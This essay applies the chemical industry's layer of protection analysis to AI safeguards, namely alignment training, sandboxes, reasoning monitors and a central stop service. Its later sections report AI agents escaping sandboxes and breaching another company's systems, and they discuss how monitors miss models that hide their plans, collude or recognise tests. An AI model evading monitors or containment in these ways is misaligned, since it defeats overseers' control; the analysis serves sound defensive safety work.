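To test independence, a technician would hold the gauge's reading at half full and apply a high level to the alarm's sensor. If the alarm did not sound, it would depend on the gauge. The altered tank cannot be tested this way because its alarm no longer has its own sensor. Such tests are useful after an upgrade, when drawings may be out of date, but they can only check for a dependence that someone already suspects. They would not reveal, for example, that both layers use the wrong tank height.

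Testing the whole loop, from the process to the valve, reveals more than testing its parts. Kenexis notes that the design may allow testing in segments, but that this requires great care. If one technician tests a sensor and another sends a simulated signal to the logic solver, neither may notice that the logic solver now receives its signal from a different sensor. Bridges and Casarez suggest auditing the evidence for each layer after one year and every five years after that. If a site's change reviews miss two dependences between layers each year, ten could accumulate between five-yearly audits. The review before each change therefore has to catch most of them, and the audit can show how well the reviews are working.

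### How often layers are missing or altered

People who visit many plants describe neglected layers as common but give few figures. Bridges and Casarez write that "many companies" have no defined programme for including every layer and initiating event in maintenance, and do not audit effectively for the gaps. Their firm has worked with more than 50 organizations, but they do not report how many had the problem. The firm sells help with such programmes, and its clients are not a random sample.

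The closest thing to a measured rate is the 1 to 4 per cent chance that someone has left a relief valve's block valve closed. Bridges and Casarez attribute this figure to site data but do not give the number of valves or sites. The figure also does not show how often alarms lose their dedicated sensors.

A site can measure its own rate with the audit that Bridges and Casarez describe. The auditor picks at least three scenarios with severe consequences from each hazard study, and from these takes about five causes and ten safeguards. Five studies give about 75 items, about 50 of them equipment and 25 operator responses. For equipment, the auditor checks that the item is in the maintenance system, that staff test it at a suitable interval, and that the last test was on time. For an operator's response, the auditor looks for written instructions, enough time to act, and records of drills.

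If an auditor checked 50 safeguards picked at random and found nothing wrong, up to about 6 per cent of the site's safeguards could still be missing or untested, at 95 per cent confidence. If five of the 50 had problems, the true share could be from 3 to 22 per cent. These ranges are narrow enough for a manager to judge whether the maintenance programme works, but too wide to set a PFD.

The audit could miss lost independence because it checks each item separately. The altered alarm would pass if its tests were up to date. To catch such losses, the auditor could also trace the initiating event and every layer on the plant for some of the scenarios, and check whether they share any parts.

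### The American standard for low-integrity layers

Until recently, many of the instrumented layers most exposed to casual changes had no standard covering their whole life. IEC 61511 has detailed rules for the safety instrumented system, but only limited ones for the control-system functions that a LOPA credits with a factor of 10. In late 2025 the International Society of Automation published ANSI/ISA-84.91.03, a standard for what it calls low-integrity protection layers. It covers instrumented layers with a claimed risk reduction of no more than 10 that a company does not intend to build to IEC 61511.

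According to a summary of the standard's contents from ISA (2025), companies must:

- write a specification for each layer, covering its sensors, logic solver, final elements, response time, bypasses and tests;
- evaluate its independence from other systems and its exposure to common-cause failures;
- carry out a functional safety assessment before putting it into service and after any modification, to verify that it still meets its objectives;
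- include its devices in a maintenance programme, with formal approval for any postponed test;
- manage bypasses, and track how often they occur and how long they last.

An engineer who changed the flow sensor used to automatically cut a fired heater to minimum fire would therefore have to reassess that function, even though it is part of the ordinary control system. The standard does not cover alarm management or cybersecurity, which are covered in other ISA documents. It also relies on IEC 61511 for the rules on which functions count as layers, so applying the standard cannot correct a LOPA that credits the wrong ones.

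In Processing Magazine, members of the *ISA-84.91.03* committee describe the standard as a record of existing good practice. Kevin Klein, a co-chair who works at Chevron, says companies were already managing these layers but "everyone was doing something different". A 2021 ISA standard already covered inspecting and testing safety controls, alarms and interlocks, and the newer one adds requirements for the rest of a layer's life, including design and modification.

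Its legal force is less clear. Processing Magazine calls compliance voluntary, but *A New Standard*, a SIS-TECH course description, calls the standard enforceable under process safety regulations. SIS-TECH is the firm of another co-chair, Angela Summers. Klein expects investigators to use the standard as a benchmark after an accident. A company that had not followed it might then have to show that its own programme was equivalent.

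### Claiming fewer layers

These controls take a lot of work. Counting the initiating event, a scenario with two layers has three pairs to compare for shared parts, and one with four layers has ten. Operator responses add to the work. Bridges and Casarez suggest that every operator practise each credited response once a year, though they acknowledge that this is not yet an industry standard. A unit with 20 operators and 30 such responses would need 600 drills a year.

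Summers says the committee did not want to create "another 61511", but she expects companies to evaluate more scenarios. Many companies have used LOPA only where they thought they needed a safety instrumented system, which left other credited functions without formal management. Bridges warns that putting more scenarios through LOPA leaves fewer people to look after existing layers. Both concerns are reasonable, and a company can address them by relying on fewer protective functions and keeping a register of them all.

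A company may not need to claim every layer to meet its risk limit. Suppose an event happens 0.1 times a year, the layers have PFDs of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the limit is 0.0001 accidents a year. The calculated frequency is 0.00001 accidents a year, so the company can drop its claim for either of the weaker layers and still meet the limit. It should drop the claim for whichever is harder to keep independent, such as an alarm that depends on a busy operator.

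The petrol tank has no such margin against a stuck gauge, so if the site stopped taking credit for the alarm, it would have to buy the stronger trip. Keeping one level switch separate and tested is probably easier. But if the site changes its control system every few months and cannot review each change properly, the stronger trip is the safer choice, because it would still protect the tank if someone connected the alarm to the wrong sensor.

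Equipment can stay in service after the LOPA stops counting it as a protection layer. Bridges and Casarez would let a site run an uncredited safeguard until it fails, unless a credited layer depends on it (an alarm response, for example, may depend on a readable sight glass). This is consistent with the calculation, which no longer counts the safeguard. But if the alarm's sensor is separate from the gauge, a working alarm would prevent about nine in ten demands on the tank's trip, so it is worth repairing even when it is uncredited.

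## Applying the independence test to layered AI safeguards

Companies that train advanced AI models now describe their safeguards much as chemical companies describe protection layers. They usually call the approach defence in depth, meaning that if one safeguard fails, another should still prevent the harm. The likelihood of that depends on whether the safeguards are independent.

### What developers and official reports claim

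OpenAI published guidelines called "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training" in September 2026. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines rely on three safeguards. Alignment training teaches a model to act as its developers intend. Containment limits what the model can reach, for example by running it in an isolated computing environment called a sandbox. Monitoring looks for misbehaviour and alerts staff. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make these safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

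The guidelines followed a serious failure in July 2026. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* recounts how, during a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) got around the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. They then gained access to systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats defence in depth as a core principle and describes how developers combine safety-trained models with filters and monitors, although attackers still often succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) claims only that if one safeguard fails, the others may still work.

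OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls monitoring, alignment and security "three reinforcing safeguards", but gives no failure probability for any of them and does not claim that such probabilities can be multiplied. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems within the law, does multiply the probabilities that an unlawful act gets past each safeguard, provided that the safeguards fail independently. It therefore spreads the safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same formula for attacks on generative systems, but adds that "nobody says what a layer is worth".

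Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, explicitly applies LOPA to AI, but counts ordinary plant control systems, alarms and trips as AI, so the layers are the same as those of the petrol tank. Wen also lists a PFD of 0.01 for a control loop, a tenth of the lowest value IEC 61511 allows for a layer in an ordinary control system. Applying the criteria to OpenAI's safeguards below is an analogy, and neither OpenAI nor IEC has adopted it as a method. The failure probabilities in the examples are illustrative.

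### When alignment training counts as a layer

In one scenario, a model in training reaches the internet without permission and breaks into another organisation's computers. If this starts because the model pursues something nobody asked for, alignment training has already failed, so it gets no credit as a layer, just like the filling control on the petrol tank.

Better alignment training still helps by making such attempts rarer. Suppose it cuts them from one training run in ten to one in a hundred. The analyst may then start from 0.01 attempts per run, but multiplying that by 0.1 to credit the model's alignment would count the same training twice.

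| What starts the scenario | Alignment training | Sandbox | Monitor that reads the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model pursues something nobody asked for | No credit | Credit possible | Credit only if it still works when the model leaves out its plan |
| An engineer leaves a gap in the network controls | Credit possible | No credit if it relies on those controls | Credit possible |
| An outsider gives the model a malicious instruction | Credit possible | Credit possible | Credit possible |

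American government agencies make a similar distinction. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes October 2026 guidance from the standards institute NIST and two security agencies on AI "control incidents". The guidance limits the term to significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. The agencies treat an action caused by an attacker's prompt as instructed.

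OpenAI's September incident fits either of the first two rows. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training reached the live internet by exploiting a mistake in the settings of the domain name system, which translates internet names into addresses. Alignment training and network isolation had both failed. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes. Whichever failure the analyst treats as the initiating event, the safeguard that failed cannot also count as a protection layer, so at most two of the three safeguards can.

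### Evidence from the model under suspicion

OpenAI's monitors use three kinds of evidence: the model's internal activity, the actions it takes with tools, and, where available, its reasoning, or chain of thought, which is text the model writes while it works on a problem. If the model starts the scenario, this evidence comes from the same source as the hazard, just as an alarm's signal does when the alarm reads the stuck gauge that started the scenario.

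The dependence is weaker than on the tank, because a misbehaving model may write down what it is about to do, which makes it easier to catch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that effective monitoring depends on how much the model reveals.

Suppose a monitor misses 5 per cent of violations when the model states its plan and 50 per cent when it does not. If the model states its plan in 90 per cent of the test cases, the monitor's measured PFD is 0.095. But if whatever went wrong in training also makes the model state its plan in only half of its real attempts, the same monitor's PFD is 0.275. The PFD used in LOPA should therefore be the monitor's PFD given the initiating event, rather than its average over the test cases.

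Records of tool use and network traffic depend less on the model's written reasoning. A log showing a connection to an outside server, for example, does not depend on the model's explanation for it. This independence requires that the model cannot alter the records, which is also why the September 2026 guidelines recommend storing transcripts where nobody can edit them. Probes that read internal activity do not rely on the written reasoning either, but their signal still comes from the model whose training has gone wrong.

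Training can also connect the alignment safeguard to the monitor. If an automated grader reads the model's reasoning when awarding points in training, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns points instead of reasoning that reveals its plans. Under OpenAI's guidelines, automated graders should not see the reasoning. According to a secondhand summary, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, the company disclosed in May 2026 that some runs had accidentally used the reasoning to calculate rewards, against its own policy. OpenAI found no clear sign that the affected models had become harder to monitor, and it asked three outside groups to review its analysis. This kind of reward error is still a plausible common cause of failure, because it could make a model both behave worse and reveal less.

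### Monitoring stages that rely on one another

The word "layer" can also refer to a stage of a single safeguard. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a monitoring system with four layers. First, probes that take little compute read internal activity. Next, an AI reviewer reads recent conversations, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. The system then alerts human responders if it finds evidence that they may need to intervene.

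Frontier training runs skip the probes, so an alert normally requires the reviewer to flag the activity and the investigator to agree. Suppose each catches nine in ten of the violations it examines. Together they catch 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, and miss 19 per cent. An analyst who treated them as independent layers would multiply 0.1 by 0.1 and estimate that they miss only 1 per cent. Adding the investigator reduces false alarms but increases missed violations, because the investigator can reject a correct flag and never sees what the reviewer missed.

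This is a sensible way to build a monitor, since the thorough checks need a lot of computing power. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. But in a LOPA the stages count as one layer. The investigator would earn separate credit only if it examined activity that the reviewer had passed and could raise the alarm by itself.

Where OpenAI does use the probes, it also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity they clear. The sample hardly improves detection. If the probes miss 10 per cent of violations, it lowers the share missed only to 9.5 per cent. But it helps show how often the probes miss violations, which tests of the whole system would not reveal.

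The monitor must also act in time. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system identifying concerning activity, and expects staff to pause the work if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. When the company replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitor, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, but more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In that scenario, the alert came too late for the monitor to be a layer against the escape. The monitor could be a layer against the breach, although another agent might need far less than 30 hours to carry one out.

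### Shared models, data, infrastructure and staff

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict the effects of their actions, recommends safeguards with partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or learned component does not defeat every layer. An auditor can look for shared dependencies by comparing lists of what each safeguard uses, as in the tank example.

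AI models would appear on most of OpenAI's lists. They review and investigate the activity of other models, and teams of the company's strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes to find weaknesses. OpenAI expects models soon to do most security work, including defending against other models. If the reviewer and the model in training come from the same base model, they may have the same blind spots. A red-teaming model with those blind spots would also tend to miss the same sandbox gaps as the reviewer. Using a model from another company would remove the common base, though both companies may have trained on much of the same text.

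Models that look separate can be connected through training, because one model's output often becomes training data for another or determines its rewards. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's training safety guidelines, developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including generating data and grading. This tracing serves the same purpose as the register of parts at a chemical plant. If a reviewer model learned from a model that later proves deceptive, the reviewer's developer needs to know before relying on it again.

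The July incident exposed a dependence in the infrastructure, because the agents exploited weaknesses in shared research systems. OpenAI says it has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services and designed its network controls so that one compromised workload or service does not by itself open a route to the internet. These changes are an attempt to remove a common cause of failure, but outsiders cannot tell from the company's description how fully it has succeeded.

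OpenAI's stop mechanism, Control Room, raises the question of a shared final element. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job must get authorisation from this central service to generate model output. A stop command takes effect within 35 seconds. OpenAI put the mechanism in the central software that runs the models because researchers often change the code for individual jobs. If the service is unavailable, all requests are denied, just as a spring-closing valve shuts when its air supply fails.

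However, any two monitors that stop a job through Control Room both depend on it, just as the tank's alarm and trip may share a valve. Denying requests by default protects against an outage but not against a fault that wrongly approves them. The service also cannot stop a copy of the model that runs somewhere else. In their October guidance, the American agencies emphasize this risk and tell operators to watch for channels through which an agent could copy a model or run it unmonitored.

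People can be a common element too. The guidelines would give several senior managers a veto over each training run. Any one of them could stop the run without persuading the others, so each additional veto can only make approval harder. But if they all read the same safety case, they may all accept the same mistaken test result. HSE asks how a second checker could notice an error that the first one missed, and the same question applies to each additional manager.

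### Whether alignment methods fail under the same conditions

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether alignment methods fail independently. They point out that ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated. To see which case is closer to the truth, they compare seven methods against seven conditions under which a method may fail.

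Three of the methods already fit the usual way of training language models: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The other four are debate between two AIs before a human judge; representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal patterns behind a behaviour; Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains the world without pursuing goals; and iterated amplification, in which a person repeatedly breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AIs. The table here counts the verdicts in Dung and Mai's table.

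| Condition | Methods that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to bear the cost of safety | 2 of 7 | 1 |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 of 7 | 1 |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | 4 of 7 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with one another | 3 of 7 | 1 |
| Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave widely | 4 of 7 | 0 |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | 4 of 7 | 0 |
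| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | 6 of 7 | 0 |

The overlap is greatest among the methods that are easiest to use today. Learning from human ratings may fail under five of the conditions, and the other two methods in the usual training process may also fail under those five. Adding them might make failure less likely under each condition, but would not protect against any condition that learning from human ratings doesn't already protect against. Debate and representation engineering share only the failure condition in the last row. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, but note that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

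Dung and Mai judged each method by argument and from earlier literature, without testing any of them together. They call the analysis exploratory, and their text and table disagree in places. For example, they write in the text that models trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in the table they mark that method as prone to neither. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, so the results do not show whether alignment training and a monitor fail together.

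Safeguards that share a failure condition will not necessarily fail together. Dung and Mai count a condition if it brings a "non-negligible chance" that the method fails. Such a condition is like a period of bad management at a plant, which makes failures more likely but not certain. The study does not estimate how common each condition is or how badly it affects each method.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI agents, takes a more favourable view of layering. It describes each layer as addressing a different failure mode and covering gaps in the others. This is a good reason to keep all the layers, but also a reason not to multiply their PFDs, because a LOPA multiplies only the PFDs of layers that can each stop the same scenario. The survey notes that guardrails on an agent's actions cannot fully neutralise an attack that poisons the information the agent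 receives. If only one of four layers is effective against such an attack, the analyst can use only that layer's PFD.

### Whether different models miss the same violations

A second reviewer built on a different language model could add a layer of monitoring, but only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. Dung and Mai compared methods, not models, so their results do not settle whether different models do so. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, "LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations". The bias named in its title is a reason to avoid having a model review its own output, but it is not evidence of how often two different models overlook the same violation.

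A developer could measure how independent two reviewers are by giving both the records of 1,000 known violations. Suppose each misses 100. If their errors were independent, about 10 violations would get past both. If 60 get past both, the second reviewer misses 60 per cent of the violations that the first missed, so its PFD in the calculation should be 0.6 instead of 0.1. Adding the second reviewer would cut the missed violations from 100 to 60.

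AI developers can test whether monitors fail together by replaying stored transcripts through any number of them. Plant operators cannot overfill a tank 1,000 times to see whether the alarm and the trip fail together. The developers' results would still apply only to the kinds of violation in those transcripts.

### Checks after each model update

AI models change much faster than chemical plants. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi notes that GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor was less than a month old when OpenAI cancelled Astra's release because of its behaviour in tests. Each new model can change the reasoning and internal activity that a monitor reads, even if nobody changes the monitor.

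OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

The company now says it evaluates models and safeguards before they move from research to internal use, and again before public release. *Towards Safe World Models* describes a similar gate, which rechecks the assumptions behind earlier safeguards whenever the system changes. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the American agencies also say operators should confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident.

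Who does the checking is less settled. OpenAI's own staff run the safety reviews, and the company says its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee may get involved. The agencies recommend independent external auditors, but their guidance is voluntary. When CIOL covered Control Room in November 2026, OpenAI had not disclosed independent test results, how often staff had used it to stop a job, or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

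### Deliberate failures and missing data

The most serious objection to using LOPA for AI is that the failures may not be accidental. Unlike a stuck gauge, an AI agent may search for a second fault. Cyberattacks already raise this problem at chemical plants, as Tantawy and colleagues showed, but with AI the source of the hazard may be the attacker. The American agencies tell developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

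A PFD is hard to define when an AI makes repeated attempts to get past a safeguard, because a demand could mean one attempt or a whole training run. If each attempt to leave a sandbox independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 95 per cent. A PFD of 0.01 would therefore be far too low for a training run with 300 attempts, even though it is correct for a single attempt.

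Real failures are also too rare to supply the numbers. A monitor would need to catch 29 real escapes without a miss to support a PFD of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. At two escapes a year, that would take more than 14 years, during which the models would change many times. Simulated escapes are easier to arrange, but the results are a poor guide to real demands if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI tells developers in its guidelines to track whether models recognise that they are being tested.

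Better reporting would help a little, because LOPA needs data on attempts that safeguards stopped. The agencies' guidance defines a control "near-miss" and asks companies to share details voluntarily. Zvi's post on GPT-6.1 Astra would go further and count even a stopped attempt as an incident.

These objections mostly concern the probabilities. Without estimating a PFD, an auditor can check whether a monitor relies on the model's own reasoning, whether the reviewer shares a base model with the system it reviews, and whether two monitors use the same stop mechanism. Such connections matter more when failures are deliberate, because an agent that discovers a shared weakness can use it against several safeguards at once. A developer that finds such a connection should stop counting the safeguards separately until it has tested them together.
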